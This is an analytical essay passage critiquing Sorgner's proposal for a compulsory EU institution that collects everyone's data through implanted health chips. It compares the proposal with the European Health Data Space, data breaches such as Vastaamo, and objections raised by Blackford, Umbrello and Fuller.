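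*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports results that point the other way. In one experiment, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park over Zoom, watched either by a research assistant or by an "AI Technology Feed", which was really an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone. Those who thought an AI was watching came up with fewer ideas (6.1 against 8.4 on average), and 31 per cent of them criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with 7 per cent of the others. When Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two kinds of monitoring more alike, the gaps shrank but did not disappear. The researchers suggest that people expect an algorithm to misread them because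 it can't take circumstances into account.

Their last study may explain part of the conflict. They asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales for a company that analysed their calls. When the company used the analysis to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human (2.5 against 2.9 out of 7). When it used the analysis only to help them improve, the difference was no longer statistically significant. So people may resent an algorithm that evaluates them but not one that helps them improve. This doesn't explain everything, since Raveendhran and Fast found a small preference for algorithms even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions.

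A health chip that privately warns its owner would be the kind of monitoring for which people mind algorithms least, which is encouraging for Sorgner. But none of these experiments involved an implant, a government or a lifetime of data, and the participants were mostly American students and online volunteers. The medical stakes also may not win people over. *Why AI Monitoring Faces Resistance*, a 2025 article about healthcare, describes research on people who decide about monitoring on patients' behalf, which found that the patient's level of danger made little difference to their anxiety about surveillance.

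### A teacher with HIV

An invented case shows what each substitute for privacy would do in practice. Anna, a primary school teacher, has HIV. Her medicine keeps the virus undetectable, so she can't pass it on through sex, and she is no danger to her pupils. Only her doctor and her sister know she has it.

Under Sorgner's scheme, a chip sends data about Anna's body to a system that also stores records of her prescriptions and regular clinic visits. She can't opt out, and neither substitute for privacy prevents the collection. One limits who can read the data, and the other affects how people react to it. In *Perspectives on Remote Monitoring via Smartphones and Wearables*, people with or at risk of eating disorders were generally comfortable being monitored because they trusted the researchers and knew their data was anonymous. But they had volunteered, and Anna's record can't be fully anonymous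 because the system has to identify her to warn her.

Algorithm-only access works best for the analysis. Suppose the software detects that Anna's medicine has stopped working and sends her a message. Her doctor changes the prescription, and nobody at the school finds out. If she collapses on a class trip, the emergency exception lets a paramedic see what she is taking. Sorgner told Delfin that the state could also pass "depersonalized" data to drug companies. Removing names would not be enough to depersonalize it. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points in place and time (Anna's home, school and clinic would provide three) were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

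A rule about who may look at the data also doesn't limit what the algorithm may do with it. Sorgner told Delfin that chips could identify people with the coronavirus for immediate isolation, and he described the phone codes used in China to tell people to stay at home. Software can turn someone's code red without any official reading her file, and the guard at the door will still see the red code. A similar program could drop Anna from a list of job applicants because she has HIV, without anyone learning of her diagnosis. Sorgner would need a second rule about which decisions an algorithm may make or trigger.

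Then somebody steals the database and puts it online. Algorithm-only access has failed, and Anna has to rely on the law and on other people's tolerance. Universal health insurance helps, because she keeps her cover whatever anyone knows about her. If the school dismisses her, she can sue for discrimination. But no court can stop parents gossiping or make her friends keep inviting her to dinner. If the parents and her friends are all perfectly tolerant, she has lost nothing according to the sanctions theory. She might disagree, because she had chosen to tell her sister and not her mother.

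Something like this happened in Finland, one of the world's more liberal countries, in 2020. A hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo emailed patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. Some paid, though probably few of them had told their therapist anything a Finnish court would have punished.

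## The European data institution he proposes

Sorgner wants a public institution to hold far more information than Vastaamo did, and to hold it about everyone. Unlike Vastaamo's patients, who had at least chosen their therapists, people would have no right to opt out.

### How the scheme would work

He described the scheme most fully in a 2020 interview with Delfin. In the United States, he said, big companies collect the data and turn into "quasi-political players", but each has only its own kind of data and must buy the rest. He said the Chinese government collects data efficiently, but according to values that Europeans can't accept. He proposes that a public body gather all the data in one place, analyse it with algorithms, and pass it on with names removed to drug companies and others. He calls this body "the government" in the interview and an EU institution in his later reply to critics.

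Implanted chips would supply the bodily data by tracking things like blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure, and would warn people as soon as a reading drifted from normal. Sorgner makes this technology sound closer than it is. He told Delfin that Swedes could already have a chip implanted in place of a passport, but the few thousand Swedes with chips have mostly used them to open doors or store train tickets. An ordinary RFID chip has no battery and works only when a reader comes near it. The closest existing product is probably an implanted glucose sensor for people with diabetes, which measures one substance, needs a transmitter on the skin, and has to be replaced by a doctor after about a year.

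Sorgner thinks participation must be compulsory because too few people would volunteer. Some would distrust the system or not understand it, and others would be lazy or happy to let their neighbours contribute instead. He compares this with organ donation. Most Germans approve of it but never register as donors, whereas in Austria, where everyone is a donor unless they object, hardly anyone objects. This is a good argument against an opt-in scheme, but it also supports an opt-out one. If Europeans treated data as Austrians treat organs, an opt-out register would be nearly complete. Blackford reports that Sorgner sees difficulties with opting out as well. At least in the interview, Sorgner wants everybody included because researchers need every patient they can find with a rare disease and because a few undetected carriers can spread an epidemic.

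He leaves most of the institution's design open. He doesn't explain who would appoint its directors, who would inspect the algorithms, or which emergencies would allow a person to look at the data. He also doesn't set a penalty for refusing the chip or cutting it out. He insists that the use of the data must be "democratic", but he mostly means that the public would share the benefits. He wants "e-governance" to make decisions about data more transparent, but transparency alone wouldn't give people a say in those decisions, and he doesn't describe how voters could change or end the scheme.

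### Whether data could pay for health insurance

In a passage that Umbrello quotes from the book, Sorgner answers the charge of expropriation by calling people's data "the payment for a service which is widely requested", namely universal health insurance. In his main example, a company would need the public data to develop a new medicine, and its contract with the government would limit what it could charge. European health systems already bargain over drug prices, so this would mainly strengthen their existing position.

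Sorgner gives no figures, so what follows is a rough estimate. Eurostat put health spending in the EU at about €3,700 per person in 2022. Meta earned about $76 (€70) per European Facebook user in 2023, the last year for which it published the figure. That is about 2 per cent of health spending per person. Google doesn't publish a figure per user, but if all of its 2023 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa (about $91 billion) had come from the EU's 449 million people, it would add roughly €190 per person and bring the total to about 7 per cent.

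Even this is probably far more than a data institution could earn. These are revenues before costs, a good part of Google's came from outside the EU, and both companies make most of their money from advertising, which Sorgner presumably doesn't want his institution to sell. Cheaper drugs wouldn't change the result much. Medicines bought outside hospitals account for roughly a seventh of EU health spending, so a 10 per cent discount on all of them would cut that spending by about 1.5 per cent. The savings could be much larger if predictive maintenance prevented a lot of illness, but the medical case for that is unproven.

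Sorgner claims only that data would cover part of the cost, and a few per cent of Europe's health spending is a lot of money. But nearly all Europeans already have health cover, so under the scheme they would hand over almost everything there is to know about them for what might be a slight cut in their contributions. Some people would accept that. According to heise online's *Merz* (2025), Friedrich Merz, then campaigning to become German chancellor, suggested a 10 per cent cut in health insurance contributions for people who share their health data. That discount is larger than the estimate can support, and people who refused would pay more than their neighbours. But they could still refuse, which makes it much easier to call the shared data a payment.

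### What the EU is already building

The EU has since adopted a less drastic scheme, the European Health Data Space. The European Commission proposed it in May 2022, after Sorgner's book came out, and he doesn't discuss it in his reply to critics. But it is the obvious comparison for his proposal, because it also aims to open a whole continent's health data to research.

| | Sorgner's proposal | European Health Data Space |
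|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | One EU institution | Hospitals, insurers, registries, app makers and others that already have it |
| What it covers | All digital traces, plus readings from implanted chips | Health records and data on what affects health, including genes, behaviour and pollution |
| Who gets access | Algorithms, people in exceptional cases, companies under contract | Applicants with a permit, for listed purposes |
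| Whether people can refuse | No | Yes, but countries may make exceptions |
| What users pay | Enough to help fund health insurance | Fees based on the cost of supplying the data |

Suppose a researcher wants to study why some people with diabetes develop kidney disease. She applies to a health data access body, a national office that checks her plan and issues a permit. Hospitals and registries must then supply the records. She analyses them in a secure computer system, with names removed or replaced by codes, and may not try to identify anyone. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, her work could include training AI, and member states may no longer require each patient's consent for such research, though they can protect especially sensitive data more strictly. The regulation also bans using the data to decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance, and Sorgner's scheme lacks this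 sort of rule.

People can opt out instead. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) explain in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* that anyone may do so at any time, without giving a reason, and may later change their mind. The choice doesn't automatically apply across borders, so a Belgian who opts out at home and is later treated in Spain may have to opt out again there. Nobody will ask people for consent first, but governments don't always make this clear. In a leaflet, SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's digital agency, tells citizens that researchers may use their data "with their consent", though it also mentions the right to object.

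The regulation also addresses Sorgner's two reasons for wanting to include everybody. A country may give public health bodies, and others working for public authorities, access to the records of people who have opted out. Access must serve an important purpose, such as research on rare diseases or protection against a serious health threat, and the body must have no other timely way of getting the data. This compulsion is much narrower than requiring everyone to have an implant.

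None of this has been tried yet. According to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025), the regulation entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from March 2027, with further duties in 2029 and 2031. Most of the rules on research access start in 2029, and those on genetic data in 2031. England's experience suggests that few people will opt out as long as they trust the system. About one patient in twenty there has opted out of having their records used for research and planning. But more than a million did so within weeks in the summer of 2021, when the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. A compulsory scheme would have kept those records, but it would also have removed people's most effective way to show their opposition to the plan.

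The Health Data Space isn't especially democratic either. *The European Health Data Space* (2026), a study by researchers in Ghent and Amsterdam, found that citizens' role in the reuse of health data remains less clearly defined. Still, the Health Data Space offers much of what Sorgner wants for medicine, without chips, location tracking or a central data store. It would make sense to see what researchers can do with it before asking for more.

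### Vaccination and the woman who wants no chip

Blackford doesn't object to compulsion as such. John Stuart Mill, a defender of liberty, thought that a society could make people give evidence in court, share in the common defence and save a life when they could. Taxes are also compulsory. Blackford allows that wearing a chip might become a similar duty if firm regulation could keep the dangers small.

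Sorgner compares the chip to compulsory vaccination. Both interfere with a person's body, and he says the law may require this only if the risks of the procedure are minimal and the benefits to society significant. He believes the chip passes this test and expects people to stop worrying about it once it is normal. But he seems to weigh the risks of the implant alone against the benefits of the whole data system. He should also count the risks of the whole system, which he calls enormous, so the chip fails by his own standard.

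Vaccination, unlike a chip, also protects other people from infection by the child who receives it. An unvaccinated child can give measles to a baby who is too young for the vaccine, while a missing medical record infects nobody. Sorgner can reply that chips would detect infections, which would matter somewhat during an epidemic. In research on ageing, one person's absence makes the results only slightly less accurate for everyone else. Unlike a vaccine, a chip would also report a child's movements for the rest of her life.

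European governments also enforce vaccination quite gently. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Czech law on childhood vaccines. The authorities had fined a father and kept unvaccinated children out of nursery school, but they hadn't vaccinated anyone by force. If Sorgner's chip worked the same way, people who could afford the fine could pay it and refuse the chip.

Blackford then imagines a woman with a strong, persistent desire not to have a chip. Sorgner defends people who want a healthy leg removed, and he upholds "morphological freedom", the right to decide what form one's body takes. Her wish is certainly no stranger than theirs. Blackford expects him to reply that the chip serves society and not just her own health, so making her wear it isn't paternalistic. But she would still have to give up a life in accordance with her own drives, which Sorgner says each person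 needs.

Sorgner doesn't discuss this example in his reply, where the part about Blackford is mostly about the word "violence". He does say there that violent and even harmful acts can be moral, and he mentions the passengers who overpowered the shoe bomber. That example doesn't help him here, because the bomber was about to kill people and this woman threatens nobody. He could exempt her and ask for some other contribution, as countries with conscription have done for conscientious objectors. I think that would be his best answer, and it would weaken the scheme only slightly if few people refused, but it would mean letting people opt out.

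### What the police and later governments could do

Blackford also asks what would happen if the police wanted the data. They might start with people who had committed serious crimes and move on to people with suspect sympathies or friends. Sorgner doesn't say whether a murder inquiry would count as one of the exceptional circumstances in which people may look at the data.

The EU has already faced this question with Eurodac, a database it launched in 2003 to store asylum seekers' fingerprints so that governments could tell which country should handle a claim. Ten years later it changed the law to let police search the fingerprints for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes. In 2021, police in Mainz used guest data from Luca, a German contact-tracing app, to find witnesses to a fatal fall at a restaurant, although the law forbade this. The prosecutors later apologised. heise online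 reports that police officers also want access to Germany's new electronic patient files. The temptation to use data for police work would be far greater in a system that recorded everyone's location and pulse.

Sorgner shares Blackford's fear, especially of elected authoritarians, but still sees no better option. He could add that an EU body would be harder to capture than a national one, since one authoritarian government couldn't rewrite its rules alone. But an unelected power, such as an occupier, could also misuse the data. Before 1940, Dutch officials kept careful population registers for ordinary administrative purposes, and these included people's religion. The German occupiers used them to find Jews, and in 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry. A central store of everyone's data would have been more useful to the occupiers than records scattered among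 hospitals.

### Bridges, thermostats and systems that are hard to remove

Umbrello thinks the problem begins with how Sorgner understands technology. In his reading of the book, Sorgner treats a technology as a tool that people can use well or badly. Umbrello holds that design makes some uses easier than others, and that technology and society keep shaping each other.

His classic example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 about the parkways Robert Moses built on Long Island. Winner said Moses kept the bridges too low for buses so that poorer New Yorkers, many of them Black, couldn't reach his beaches. Later historians have disputed the story, partly because buses were already banned from those parkways. Umbrello adds that the barrier mattered less once more people could afford cars. The general point doesn't depend on Moses's motives, since a low bridge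 stops buses whatever its builder intended.

A more recent case is closer to Sorgner's plan. During a heatwave in Colorado in 2022, the electricity company Xcel stopped thousands of customers from turning down their smart thermostats, which it couldn't have done with old-fashioned ones. (Umbrello says that Xcel makes the Nest thermostat, but Google does.) The customers had chosen to join a programme that paid them for giving Xcel some control, and they could leave it afterwards. People with compulsory chips would have neither choice.

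Umbrello also worries that a health system could make monitoring a condition of care. He points to hospitals that refused to treat unvaccinated people during the pandemic. At least some of those hospitals had medical reasons, since transplant patients are very vulnerable to infection. But if data pays for health insurance, as Sorgner wants, a government could plausibly treat people who remove their chips as having stopped paying for their insurance.

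People might notice such effects too late to undo them. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can't know all the consequences of a technology until it is in use, and by then it may be very hard to remove. The EU's Covid certificate is a mixed example. The digital rights network EDRi, in *What's behind the EU's digitalisation push?*, calls it "a dangerous precedent" that created a continent-wide infrastructure for health surveillance and controlling movement. The EU let the certificate law lapse in June 2023, so governments sometimes give up such powers. But by then the World Health Organization had agreed to take over the technology for a global network of health certificates.

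Sorgner denies that he sees technology as a mere tool. He says in the reply that technologies have norms and values built in, and that a store of personal data makes authoritarian abuse more likely. But he thinks abuse isn't inevitable and that people could use the same system democratically "under the appropriate cultural circumstances". This is a fair answer to the charge of naivety, but it doesn't help with the Collingridge dilemma, because cultural circumstances can change while the system stays in place. He would need a way to shut down the institution and destroy its data, and he doesn't propose one. A time limit on the law and a trial with volunteers would be a first step.

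### Whether anyone could run it

Fuller, in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, describes Sorgner's aim as a "welfare superstate". It would need about as much data as China collects, but would use it for personalised health care and a slower pace of life. Fuller finds this goal modest by transhumanist standards, but he complains that Sorgner gives no indication of how Europe could build the administration it needs.

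He suggests that Sorgner study the 1920s debate about whether planners could run an economy without using market prices to judge what people needed. He also suggests studying Project Cybersyn, in which the British management theorist Stafford Beer linked Chile's state-owned factories by telex to a control room in Santiago. A military coup ended the project in 1973, before anyone could learn how well it would work.

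Sorgner replies that China has already built something comparable, but this leaves unanswered most of Fuller's question about how Europe would do it. The EU has much less power over its members than China's government has over its provinces. The EU treaties let national governments run their own health services, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent in medicine. A compulsory implant would probably need treaty changes that all 27 countries accept.

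A smaller plan failed in Iceland. In 1998 its parliament authorised a database of the whole population's health records, which the company deCODE was to build. Iceland had about 275,000 people, good records and a willing government. But around 20,000 people opted out, the Supreme Court found the privacy safeguards inadequate in 2003, and nobody built the database. Sorgner admits that Europe is culturally and technically a long way from his system, but argues that cultures can change quickly. That is a reason to think the plan possible, but it leaves Fuller's question about how to carry it out unanswered.

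### Why some readers see a warning

In *Big Data, Digital Authoritarianism, and Transhumanism*, an abstract for an August 2025 conference of the European Consortium for Political Research, Schussler groups Sorgner with Bostrom as a thinker who warns that new technologies could lead to digital authoritarianism. She draws on Sorgner to call for democratic regulation of data collection, to prevent abuse and stop any one bloc from gaining too much power. Others read Sorgner as an advocate of surveillance.

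Sorgner's expressions of fear and his criticism of Silicon Valley and Beijing support this reading. Other readers start from his recommendations. Beranek (2022), in *Transhumanism gets an upgrade*, imagines newcomers asking how Sorgner can cherish so many ways of living and still accept total surveillance through chips. Talovic warns that Sorgner's lines about chips and surveillance could do him great damage if quoted out of context.

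Sorgner wants the institution to collect as much data as it can, with strict limits on who may see it. Someone who hears that he wants "democratic" regulation of data will probably think instead of limits on what governments and companies may collect. Schussler's abstract lists biometric implants, which Sorgner would make compulsory, among the technologies that threaten freedom and privacy.
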